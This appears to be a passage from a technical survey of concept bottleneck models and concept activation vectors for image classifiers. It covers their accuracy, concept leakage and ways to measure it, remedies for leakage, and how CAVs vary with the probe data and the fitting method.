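*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* describes the post-hoc CBM as comparable to the original network on every dataset except CIFAR-100, but it also lost 11 points on CIFAR-10 and more than 8 on ISIC. On HAM10000, it came close to the original with eight concepts. The hybrid version recovers most of the lost performance by adding back a part that the concepts don't explain, much like IBD's residual. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes a similar variant as less faithful to the bottleneck.

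If the network is CLIP, which maps images and text into the same space, the vector for the word "stripes" can replace a CAV. With such vectors, accuracy rose to 0.833 on CIFAR-10 and 0.600 on CIFAR-100. But CLIP is less reliable for specialist concepts, such as the blue-whitish veil that dermatologists look for in melanoma.

### Label-free CBMs

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, use CLIP to supply concept labels for other networks. They prompt the language model GPT-3 to list the important features of each class, the things often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then remove long phrases, near-duplicates and phrases too similar to a class name.

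CLIP scores how well each remaining phrase matches each training image. A linear layer on the network's fixed activations then learns one output per concept that varies across images much as CLIP's scores do. To compare the outputs with the scores, the method standardizes both, cubes every value and takes the cosine, so images with strong matches count most. It drops any concept whose similarity on held-out images is below 0.45. This filter partly checks whether a concept can be read linearly from the activations, but it measures agreement with CLIP rather than with the true concept.

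On ImageNet, the model reached 72.0% accuracy, against 76.1% for the original network and 74.4% for a sparse linear head without named concepts. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 65.1%, 70.1% and 58.3%. Oikarinen and colleagues also report 74.3% accuracy on birds, against 59.6% for post-hoc CBMs. But the two methods started from different networks, which scored 76.7% and 61.2% respectively. Relative to its own original network, the model lost 2.4 points and the post-hoc CBM lost 1.6.

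The ImageNet model computes 4,505 concept scores from 2,048 activations, so the bottleneck need not discard any information. The main restriction is that each class can use only 25 to 35 concepts on average.

### Accurate labels from wrong concepts

Recent work has narrowed the accuracy gap. In *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025), the unrestricted network was still the most accurate on every dataset, with label-free models ahead of post-hoc ones. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) converted more than 40 trained classifiers into CBMs without using CLIP or concept labels, and report higher accuracy than supervised CBMs based on CLIP. *AnyBottle* (2026) reports accuracy equal to or higher than the original network's on six datasets. On three of them, the model reached 90% of its full accuracy with 27 or fewer concepts.

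In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) say that earlier CBMs often perform well below ordinary networks once one controls for leakage. They find candidate concepts in the network itself, using a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions. A language model that accepts images names the candidates and then labels up to 1,000 images per concept. They train a new concept layer on these labels rather than using the autoencoder's directions as the bottleneck, because a name is only a hypothesis about what a direction represents.

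High accuracy does not show that the vectors in a concept bottleneck model represent the concepts they are named after. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) found that models using real concept vectors were only marginally more accurate on CIFAR-100 than models using the same number of random vectors. Their explanation is that if the activations occupy only m dimensions, their projections onto m random vectors almost always determine them completely, so the head can recover whatever the original classifier used.

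They then tested the concepts directly on synthetic images of single objects with known shapes, colours and textures. For each model, they compared the trained head with a fixed head that applies the correct rule from concepts to labels. Guessing would give 3% accuracy.

| Source of concept labels or images | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy, trained head | Label accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
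| Images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |

The first two rows are post-hoc CBMs. CAVs learned from abstract patterns for the same concepts transferred badly to the objects, but the trained head hid the failure. The other rows use automatic or deliberately corrupted labels. Random errors largely cancelled out, but the systematic errors of CLIP and the object detector Grounding DINO did not.

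Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, found a similar mismatch using concept lists written by experts. On birds, a label-free CBM had an F1 score of 0.68 for the species, against 0.69 for a CBM trained on expert labels. Their concept scores, which the researchers describe as the area under the ROC curve, were 0.25 and 0.91. Values below 0.5 would normally mean worse than guessing, so the exact size of this gap is hard to interpret. A CBM trained on labels from Grounding DINO had a concept score of 0.79. Grounding DINO did much better on birds than on the synthetic shapes, so automatic labels need checking for each task.

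### Do concepts help people decide?

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested CBMs with 705 participants. One group of 363 judged whether emails were fraudulent, and another of 342 told two species of sparrow apart in photographs. Each CBM used linear classifiers to read six concepts from a fixed network and a linear head to classify each item from those concepts, much like a post-hoc CBM. Every participant judged ten items, eight of which the model classified correctly.

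| Support | Emails, correct | Sparrows, correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

For sparrows, only the two versions with concepts were significantly better than no support, and neither was significantly better than the label alone. Someone who always followed the model would have scored 80%. For emails, all three kinds of support helped about equally, but seeing the concepts made participants less likely to repeat the model's mistakes. They were right on 68% of the emails that the model got wrong, compared with 55% for those who saw only its label.

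About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did so. In the sparrow task, those who did scored 86%, significantly more than participants who had only the label. Taken together, all participants who could change concepts changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts but only 5% of the correct ones, so they mostly used the feature as intended. More motivated participants may have been more likely to intervene, which could explain part of the gain, although leaving out the inactive participants made no such difference in the email task. Bogani and colleagues attribute the better result for sparrows to the task being unfamiliar and the concepts being easy to see. They had also selected pictures in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand.

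## Leakage in concept bottleneck models

The label head of a CBM receives only the predicted concept values, so those values should explain every prediction. A concept such as "striped" is either present or absent, but the model usually gives it a graded ("soft") value, such as 0.62 or 0.97, rather than one rounded to 0 or 1 (a "hard" value). Both of these soft values mean "present", but the label head can treat them differently. The model leaks if the difference between them contains information that goes beyond the concepts and helps predict the label.

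### The first tests

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used the same knee X-rays and bird photographs as Koh and colleagues. They first used saliency maps to check whether a concept prediction depends on the matching part of the image. Their main method was Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of three saliency methods highlighted the leg for "leg colour". Joint and independent training gave the same result, even on pictures where both models predicted the concept correctly.

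One explanation is that all photographs of a species have the same attribute labels, so a model can infer the wing pattern from any feature that reveals the species. Margeloiu and colleagues warn that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to CBMs, so the maps are at most suggestive evidence.

In their other main test, which does not depend on saliency maps, they trained knee models with a single concept each and compared them with an oracle, a label head that receives the true value of that concept. Averaged over the ten concepts, the error in the knee grade was 0.69 for the oracle, 0.68 for independent training, 0.64 for sequential training and 0.47 for joint training. A joint model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42. Joint models therefore did almost as well with one concept as with ten, which is possible only if the predicted value of that concept contains other information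 about the grade. Margeloiu and colleagues describe the sequential models as similar to the oracle, but these models had a lower error than the oracle for nine of the ten concepts and the same error for the tenth.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential models leak. They trained a model to tell odd from even handwritten digits using only the concepts "is 4" and "is 5". They removed all 4s and 5s from the training and test images, so both concepts were always absent and their true values could not help. The concept predictor was trained without parity labels, but a head trained on its soft values was still right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

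The model's concept probabilities still varied from image to image because each depends on how far the image lies from the concept's boundary. The probability for "is 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images differ most, and that position alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy.

*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the mechanism in two dimensions. Four groups of points lie at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2, with labels 0, 1, 0 and 1 respectively. The concept is present in the upper two groups. Each label is equally common with and without the concept, so knowing whether the concept is present doesn't help predict the label. But the soft concept value increases with height, so a flexible head can separate all four groups.

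Even meaningless concepts can be useful in this way. Mahinpei and colleagues cut the space of digit images with random hyperplanes and called each side a concept. With 100 of these concepts, the label head predicted parity with 92% accuracy from soft values and 78% from binary labels. With a single random concept, its accuracy was 59% from soft values and 56% from binary labels. An accurate label head is therefore weak evidence that the concepts matter to the task.

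### Where a concept prediction looks

In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) later tested whether concept predictions depend on the relevant image regions by masking parts of a bird instead of using saliency maps. The scores of several affected concepts rose when they should have fallen. Two of the four concept predictions they display became wrong, yet the CBM still named the species correctly. This is a single example, but they also cite earlier locality tests in which concept predictions responded to features outside the concept's own region.

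A failed locality test does not by itself prove leakage, because a model may infer a wing pattern from the beak and still output a value that encodes only the wing pattern. A model that uses only the wing region may still leak if its output encodes details of the wing that are not part of the concept.

Huang and colleagues also measured how the network organizes the filters that support its concepts. Their score is high when each group of similar filters serves one concept and each concept's filters fall into one group. Three models had bird concept accuracies between 90.6% and 91.5%, but their scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.62. Accuracy is thus a poor indicator of this organization, although each figure comes from one training run. A high score also does not guarantee that the filters respond to the right region.

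### A linear head that needs leakage

A linear label head can encourage leakage. For example, suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present (c1 XOR c2). The model predicts the values below.

| True concepts | Predicted values | Label | Sum of predicted values | Sum of true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.4) | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |
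| (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.9) | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0.6, 0.6) | 0 | 1.2 | 2 |

Every concept prediction is correct at a threshold of 0.5, and a linear head that returns 1 when the predictions sum to more than 1.25 gets every label right. A linear head given the true concept values could get at most three of the four labels right, as with the earlier class of scenes in which a and b agree.

The model succeeds by lowering each concept's value from 0.9 to 0.6 when the other concept is also present. A value of 0.6 for the first concept therefore encodes the presence of the second, and a user would be mistaken to read it as mild doubt about the first.

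Suppose the user replaces the concept predictions with the true values. The sums become 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the head returns 0, 0, 0 and 1, so only the first label is still right. Replacing the first concept alone leaves two labels right. The concept predictions were already correct, so the intervention only removed the extra information.

### Separating the causes

Unlike the XOR label, many labels depend on something outside the listed concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues drew three independent random numbers and defined three concepts, one for whether each number was positive. The label was 1 if at least two were positive. They trained a joint CBM with only the first two concepts. When these two agree, they determine the label. When they differ, the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a classifier given only their true values can be at most 75% accurate. The CBM's accuracy exceeded 90%.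 Each of its two concept outputs also helped predict the missing concept, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.75.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. They removed concepts from three synthetic datasets, the bird photographs and a collection of skin lesions, and trained models with low, medium and high weight on the concept loss. Leakage rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and weight, so an incomplete concept list is the best-supported of the causes.

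Correlation between concepts can also lead to leakage. If hooves and stripes occur together in 95% of the images, a predictor for "striped" that detects hooves instead will be right 95% of the time, and its value will give the head information about hooves. Parisini and colleagues suggest that this duplication helps a model withstand its own errors, because the head can recover a badly predicted concept from the value of another. Concept values can also carry information about each other when the concepts are uncorrelated in the data. When Mahinpei and colleagues gave their model all three independent concepts, each value still predicted the other two with an area under the curve of 0.63 to 0.67.

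To test the linear head, Parisini and colleagues changed the labels of the three synthetic datasets so that they depended on combinations of concepts. Leakage rose in seven of the nine pairings of dataset and concept-loss weight, and a high weight was generally not enough to prevent it. Linear heads trained on the true concepts reached accuracies of 69%, 81% and 86% on the changed tasks.

The 69% is puzzling because a linear head can compute the label in that dataset exactly. According to the paper's formula, the label is 1 when the third concept and at least one of the other two are present, which is true exactly when c1 + c2 + 2·c3 exceeds 2.5. Either the experiment used a different label or training did not find the best linear head, so this dataset is weaker evidence about linearity than the other two. Parisini and colleagues could not repeat the test on the birds or skin lesions because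 a linear head already predicts those labels almost perfectly from the true concepts.

The weight on the concept loss and the form of the concept predictions passed to the head both affect how much a model leaks, whatever the cause. In the same study, leakage fell as the weight rose but levelled off above zero. At very high weights, some models failed to learn the label, and leakage sometimes increased again. Models that pass unbounded scores to the head also had higher minimum leakage than models that pass probabilities.

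### Measuring leakage

Mahinpei and colleagues' digit experiment is an irrelevant-concept test, which restricts the model to concepts that should not predict the label and checks whether they do. Debole and colleagues extend the idea to a list of concepts. They sort the concepts from least to most correlated with the label, then train one pair of linear classifiers on the first concept, another pair on the first two, and so on. In each pair, one classifier receives predicted concept values and the other receives true ones. The leakage score averages the gaps in F1 score in favour of the predicted values, scaled to a maximum of 1.

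*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy that any predictor could reach from the true concepts, or zero if the difference is negative. In the example with a missing concept, leakage is more than 15 percentage points.

Information-theoretic measures use entropy, H, which is the uncertainty about a variable in bits. Mutual information, I, is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, ask how much the predicted values ĉ add about the label y once the true concepts c are known:

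I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

They estimate the two terms with two classifiers, one trained on the true concepts and the other on both sets of values. In synthetic data with a known amount of leakage, the estimate generally fell as the leakage fell. But it also depended on the type of classifier, and in small datasets it was occasionally negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

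Parisini and colleagues instead examine each concept separately. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) measures how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than the true concept does:

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

Their interconcept leakage score (ICL) applies the same comparison to pairs of concepts:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i)·H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j) / √(H(c_i)·H(c_j)))

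Subtracting the true values keeps concepts that really are correlated from counting as leakage. The benchmark is an intervention score, which is the accuracy of a head trained on true concepts minus the accuracy of the model's own head when it receives true concepts.

The measures disagree about the XOR example. The figures below assume that the four cases are equally common.

| Measure | Result for the XOR example |
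|---|---|
| Accuracy above the best predictor from true concepts | 0 |
| Information added once the true concepts are known | 0 bits |
| CTL | 1 |
| ICL | 1 |
| Intervention score | 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 |

The first two results are zero because the true concepts together already determine the label. These two measures detect only information that is missing from the concept list, so they miss leakage that only compensates for the limits of a linear head. CTL and ICL reach their maximum because either predicted value alone reveals the label and the other concept, while a single true value reveals neither. However, CTL and ICL consider only one value or one pair at a time, so they can miss information that only a larger set of values reveals.

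Concept and label accuracy may not reveal leakage. On rendered 3D shapes, Parisini and colleagues compared two CBMs that had perfect concept and label accuracy but intervention scores of 0 and 0.67. Across eight dataset settings, the correlation between CTL and the intervention score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The older Oracle Impurity Score had a lower correlation with the intervention score in every setting, and its value was above zero even for models whose binary concepts could not leak. The intervention score is also an imperfect benchmark, because a model can respond well to interventions and still leak.

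### Binary concepts and what rounding removes

The simplest remedy is to round each predicted value to 0 or 1 before it reaches the head. Lockhart and colleagues tested this with a head that predicts the majority label of the three most similar training examples. They also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units of the network during prediction. They repeated each prediction, rounded every result and passed the average to the head, so its input also reflected how much the predictions for each concept varied.

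| Task | Soft values | Binary values | Binary values with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label unrelated to the concept | 85.6% | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Digit parity without 3s and 4s | 67.3% | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| Label depends on slight ambiguity of the concept | 99.5% | 48.6% | 59.5% |
| Label depends on strong ambiguity of the concept | 99.7% | 51.9% | 95.2% |

Rounding the concept values to binary removes the leakage in the first two tasks. In the last two, it also removes the model's uncertainty about the concept, which is legitimate evidence. Dropout recovered most of the loss when the concept was strongly ambiguous, but little of it when the concept was only slightly ambiguous. Averaging soft values over the repetitions did not help, because the averages still leaked.

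Rounding also lowers accuracy whenever the concept list is incomplete. When the list was complete, Parisini and colleagues found almost no leakage in independently trained models with binary concepts. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only existing scheme that meets the original aims of CBMs.

### Side channels and concept embeddings

Other remedies try to keep the accuracy by carrying the missing information separately. In a model with a side channel, the head receives some unlabelled values in addition to the concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues added one unlabelled value to their model with a missing concept, but this value did not reliably learn that concept. The labelled values still contained information about the missing concept, and the unlabelled value sometimes contained information about the labelled concepts.

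Kalampalikis and colleagues add two restrictions. The user specifies which concepts may influence which other concepts and classes, and training limits how much the model relies on the side channel. In their clothing example, "T-shirt", "pullover" and "shirt" all depend on the concept "tops", so only the side channel can legitimately distinguish them. They report that the model can avoid leakage and match an unrestricted network even when concepts are missing. However, no concept explains the part of the prediction that comes from the side channel, as in the hybrid post-hoc CBMs. Parisini and colleagues warn that a model may rely on the side channel so heavily that it bypasses the concepts.

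Concept embedding models replace each concept value with a vector. For concept i, the network computes one vector v⁺ for "present", another v⁻ for "absent" and a probability p, and passes this mixture to the head:

p·v⁺ + (1 − p)·v⁻

An intervention sets p to 0 or 1. Because the network computes both vectors from the image, they can encode almost any information about it. Removing 90% of the concepts hardly changes how accurately these models label birds, so their predictions cannot depend mainly on the named concepts.

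Parisini and colleagues found that a higher weight on the concept loss made each vector contain more information about its own concept but also about the others. In two datasets, the vector that matched the true concept also contained more information about the label than the other vector did. Inserting a true concept then selects the more informative vector, so leakage can produce a good response to interventions. Concept embeddings therefore preserve accuracy largely by allowing leakage.

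### Minimal CBMs

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) attribute leakage to the concept loss, which requires each value to encode its concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding other information. A value could in principle encode the whole image and still meet this requirement.

Their minimal CBM adds a penalty for variation in a concept's value that the concept itself does not determine. For a binary concept, the penalty is proportional to the squared distance between the value and a fixed target, which is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Under an ordinary concept loss, 2 and 5 can both indicate that the concept is present, but the penalty pushes both towards 3. Adding random noise to the values during training makes any small remaining differences less useful. The targets also give the user a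 definite number to insert during an intervention, whereas Koh and colleagues had to use percentiles of the training scores.

To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties of the images out of the concept list. They then measured how much the concept values reduced uncertainty about these properties beyond what the true concepts already revealed. The table compares an ordinary CBM with a minimal CBM under the strongest penalty.

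| Dataset | Uncertainty removed, CBM | Uncertainty removed, minimal CBM | Label accuracy, CBM | Label accuracy, minimal CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (rendered shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

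On the two synthetic datasets, the penalty removed the extra information and accuracy fell sharply. The listed concepts are weak predictors of those labels, so most of the ordinary CBM's accuracy came from leakage. Concept accuracy was 100% for all the models on both datasets. The penalty removed much less of the extra information on photographs, and almost none on CIFAR-10.

With the weakest penalty on Shapes3D, the values removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty, but label accuracy was 100%. A small amount of measured leakage can therefore support a large share of the predictions.

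Minimal CBMs with weak or medium penalties also generally improved the most after interventions, while correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error of ordinary CBMs. On AwA2, where all models retained little extra information, the methods responded almost identically. The user has to choose the strength of the penalty, and the withheld properties that guided this test would be unknown in practice, so Almudévar and colleagues suggest using measures that need only the listed concepts instead.

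### What a non-linear head would fix

A non-linear head can compute XOR from the true concepts, so training no longer has to distort the predicted values, but the head loses the single weight per concept that makes a linear head easy to read. Adding the concept "exactly one of the two is present" would also work and would keep the head linear, but someone would first have to identify that concept.

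The other causes of leakage do not depend on a linear head. The heads were non-linear in both the digit experiment and the missing-concept experiment. In the missing-concept experiment, the label was a thresholded linear function of the three true concepts, so the leakage made up for the missing concept rather than for a restricted head.

Leakage can also occur when the linear scene-factor assumption holds. Suppose the activations are (c, z), where c is the concept, z is an unlisted scene factor and both are −1 or +1. The factors add, each has a single direction, and a flat boundary separates the two values of c. If the model computes the concept value as c + 0.5z, the sign is always correct, but the four possible values (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5) also determine z exactly, so purity fails even though the other three claims behind concept vectors hold.

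Linear methods for removing leaked information from the values also have limits. Concept whitening rotates a layer's activations so that each concept has its own axis, and removes correlations between the axes. Mahinpei and colleagues applied it to images of digits and could still predict every concept from every axis they tested. One reason is that correlation measures only linear dependence. If x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, although x determines x² completely.

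## How the examples and the fitting method change a concept vector

TCAV, Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD) and post-hoc CBMs all estimate concept vectors from a limited set of labelled images. The user chooses the images that show the concept, the images to compare them with, and the rule that turns the two sets into a vector. Two users can therefore study the same concept in the same layer of the same network and get different vectors. Collecting more images removes some of these differences, but others remain however many images there are.

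### One network, two probe datasets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained a ResNet18 twice, using a different probe dataset each time. The network sorts photographs into the 365 scene classes of Places365. The probe datasets were ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), both subsets of Broden with labels for objects and their parts.

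They first tried a simple linear explanation that predicts the network's output from the true concept labels, much as ELUDE does. For "hockey arena", the strongest concepts were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. They then labelled 123 filters with Network Dissection, and for 60 of them the two datasets gave very different labels. One filter was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Other pairs of labels differed only in wording, such as "autobus" and "bus".

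The TCAV experiment used CAVs trained for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the two datasets combined. The table shows five of these concepts, chosen at random, and the average over all 32, with the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for each vector.

| Concept | AUC, ADE20k | AUC, Pascal | Cosine between the two CAVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.966 | 0.930 | 0.267 |
| Box | 0.830 | 0.801 | 0.086 |
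| Pole | 0.890 | 0.793 | 0.059 |
| Bag | 0.794 | 0.754 | 0.006 |
| Rock | 0.926 | 0.828 | −0.024 |
| Average of 32 | 0.920 | 0.881 | 0.087 |

Each of the two vectors for a concept usually detects it well in its own dataset, but the vectors are almost perpendicular. Their cosine is 0.087, so the part of one vector that lies along the other accounts for less than 1% of its squared length. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that another dataset would produce a similar vector.

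Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the contents of the datasets cause the difference. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but 0.5% of ADE20k images. They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data but acknowledge that few large image collections have concept labels.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the classes

Explaining "bedroom" through "bed" suggests that the network first recognizes the bed and then infers the room. This would be odd if beds were harder to recognize than bedrooms. To compare the difficulty of concepts and classes, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers for the concepts on the activations of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. They scored both concepts and classes by normalized average precision, which corrects for how common each is.

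| Concepts and classes | Median score, concepts | Median score, classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts, Places365 scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| Bird attributes, bird species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

They also looked at IBD's explanations of ten randomly chosen scene classes, taking the five concepts with the largest coefficients for each class. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five of its concepts scored lower, from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door".

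Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn. But their comparison of concepts with classes favours the classes, because a whole network was trained to recognize the classes, while each concept was learned only by a linear classifier on activations from that network. Several unreliable concepts can also together support a reliable prediction. For example, if nine detectors are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote is right 90% of the time. A low score for a concept's classifier is therefore a good reason to distrust the concept's vector, but weaker evidence that the network does not use the concept.

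### How many concepts people can use

IBD chooses from 660 concepts, and the bird CBMs use 112. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to find out how many concepts are useful in a linear explanation. Each participant saw ten images, marked which listed concepts were present, and guessed which of four classes the network had predicted. The interface calculated each class's explanation score from the participant's marks. A separate group saw ten example images per class instead of concepts.

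| Explanation | Concepts recognized | Median time per image | Network's class predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the concept explanations, the last column assumes that the participant picks the class with the highest explanation score. Participants took more time with longer lists and overlooked more concepts, but they predicted the network's output about as well. Even the shortest list was only slightly better than the examples.

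The recommended limit of 32 concepts comes mainly from a different question, in which participants saw how many of the network's predictions an explanation with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts would match and chose the one they preferred. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. The limit therefore largely reflects the preferences of people with little experience of machine learning. A developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

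### The images without the concept

Users usually choose the concept images with care and take whatever is available for the other set. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treat the CAV as a random vector to work out how it depends on both sets. The simplest case is a CAV that points from the average activations of the other images to the average activations of the concept images. Write μ_c and Σ_c for the mean and covariance of the concept images' activations, μ_r and Σ_r for those of the other images, and n_c and n_r for the numbers of images. Then

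expected CAV = μ_c − μ_r

covariance of the CAV = Σ_c / n_c + Σ_r / n_r

The covariance shrinks as the user adds images. The expected CAV stays the same, and it depends on μ_r as much as on μ_c.

For example, suppose one activation is 1 for stripes and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 for close-ups and 0 otherwise. The concept images are close-ups of striped cloth, so their average is (1, 1). If the other images are ordinary photographs without stripes, their average is (0, 0) and the CAV points along (1, 1). If they are close-ups of plain cloth, their average is (0, 1) and the CAV points along (1, 0). With ordinary photographs, the "striped" vector also responds to close-ups, and collecting more photographs of the same kind would not change this.

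Schnoor and colleagues call the choice of these other images rather arbitrary and largely overlooked. As a worst case, they demonstrate an attack that manipulates a CAV to make TCAV scores misleading.

### How variability falls with sample size

Labelled concept images are much harder to collect than random images. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau therefore keep the concept images fixed and vary the number of random images, N. They measure a CAV's variability by summing the variances of its entries. For CAVs from logistic regression, they prove under mild conditions that this sum falls in proportion to 1/N. Using ten times as many random images reduces the variance to a tenth and the typical deviation to about a third.

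The experiments used between 10 and 300 random images, with 50 CAVs fitted for each number of images. As the number of images grew, the variability of the CAVs fell at roughly the predicted rate in four image classifiers, including a vision transformer, and in models for text and tables. The choice of layer and the settings of the fitting method mainly changed the amount of variability and had little effect on how quickly it fell.

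The result covers only the variation from drawing random images. As N grows, the CAV converges to a limit that still depends on which concept images were used, and a typical Broden concept has only about 50 of them.

The variance of each image's sensitivity also falls in proportion to 1/N, but the variance of the TCAV score often levels off because the score counts signs, and sensitivities near zero keep changing sign. For stable TCAV scores, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random images among several runs and averaging the results. The variance of the average fell as they divided 2,000 random images among more runs.

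Schnoor and colleagues dispute this advice in *α-TCAV*, because each run then has fewer images and a noisier CAV. Suppose an image's true sensitivity is 1, and its estimate from 100 random images has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate is then positive 84% of the time, so this image contributes about 0.84 to an average over 20 runs. With all 2,000 images in one run, the standard deviation falls to 0.22 and the estimate is almost always positive. The averaged score therefore depends partly on how the user divided the images. Dividing them helps when an image's true sensitivity is zero, because a single run on all the images gives 0 or 1 at random, while the average over 20 runs stays near 0.5.

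They instead fit one CAV to all the images and replace the sign with the smooth curve described earlier. Assuming normally distributed errors, they show that with a suitable steepness, the resulting score has the same mean as the averaged score and no larger variance.

### The best separating direction

A vector can be stable and still point in the wrong direction for the user's purpose. Suppose the activations are

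(t + e, e)

where t is the concept, either −1 or +1, and e is noise that averages zero and is independent of t. Changing t from −1 to +1 always moves the activations by (2, 0), so the concept acts along (1, 0).

A linear classifier can do better than reading along (1, 0), where the noise interferes. It can subtract the second activation from the first:

(t + e) − e = t

The direction (1, −1) therefore separates the two groups perfectly. Its second entry is negative because the second activation helps cancel the noise, so the entry doesn't show how the concept affects that activation.

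The earlier example with a second concept in place of the noise gave the same CAV, which leads to the same error. If the class score equals the second activation, the score does not depend on the concept. Yet the sensitivity is −0.71 for every image, which wrongly implies that the concept always counts against the class. More examples cannot correct this, because the classifier is already perfect.

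The difference between the group averages avoids this error. The average activations are (1, 0) for t = +1 and (−1, 0) for t = −1, so the difference points along (1, 0) and the sensitivity is zero. With a finite sample, the noise does not cancel completely, so the sensitivity is slightly positive or negative. A single run could therefore still give a TCAV score of 0 or 1, but the sign of the sensitivity would vary between samples.

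However, the direction (1, 0) is a worse detector. If e is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a threshold on the reading along it is right only 84% of the time.

A standard formula for linear classifiers, Fisher's discriminant, shows when the two directions differ. It gives the separating direction as

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ_1 − μ_0)

where μ_1 and μ_0 are the group averages and Σ is the covariance within the groups. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ turns the vector away from directions in which the activations vary for other reasons. If they vary equally in all directions and without correlation, w is parallel to the difference of the averages. To see the turn in the example, let e have variance σ² and add a little independent noise with variance s² to each activation. The formula then gives

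w ∝ (σ² + s², −σ²)

Without the shared noise e, this is (1, 0). As the shared noise grows, the direction approaches (1, −1).

### Pattern-CAVs

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, took up this distinction from brain-imaging research. A classifier's weights form a filter, which predicts the concept label from the activations. Pahde and colleagues reverse the regression and predict each activation from the label. The resulting vector, the Pattern-CAV, is

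h = cov(activations, t) / var(t)

For a concept that is either present or absent, they prove that h is the difference between the two group averages.

The Pattern-CAV is also more reliable when activations have different scales. Suppose a concept shifts the activations along (1, 1), and logistic regression without a penalty on large weights also finds (1, 1). If the first activation becomes ten times as large, the concept's shift becomes (10, 1), and so does the Pattern-CAV. The regression's weight on that activation falls to a tenth, so its vector becomes (0.1, 1), and the cosine between this vector and the concept's shift falls from 1 to 0.2. Scaling all activations to a similar range before fitting would reduce this problem, but Pahde and colleagues report that users commonly skip this step.

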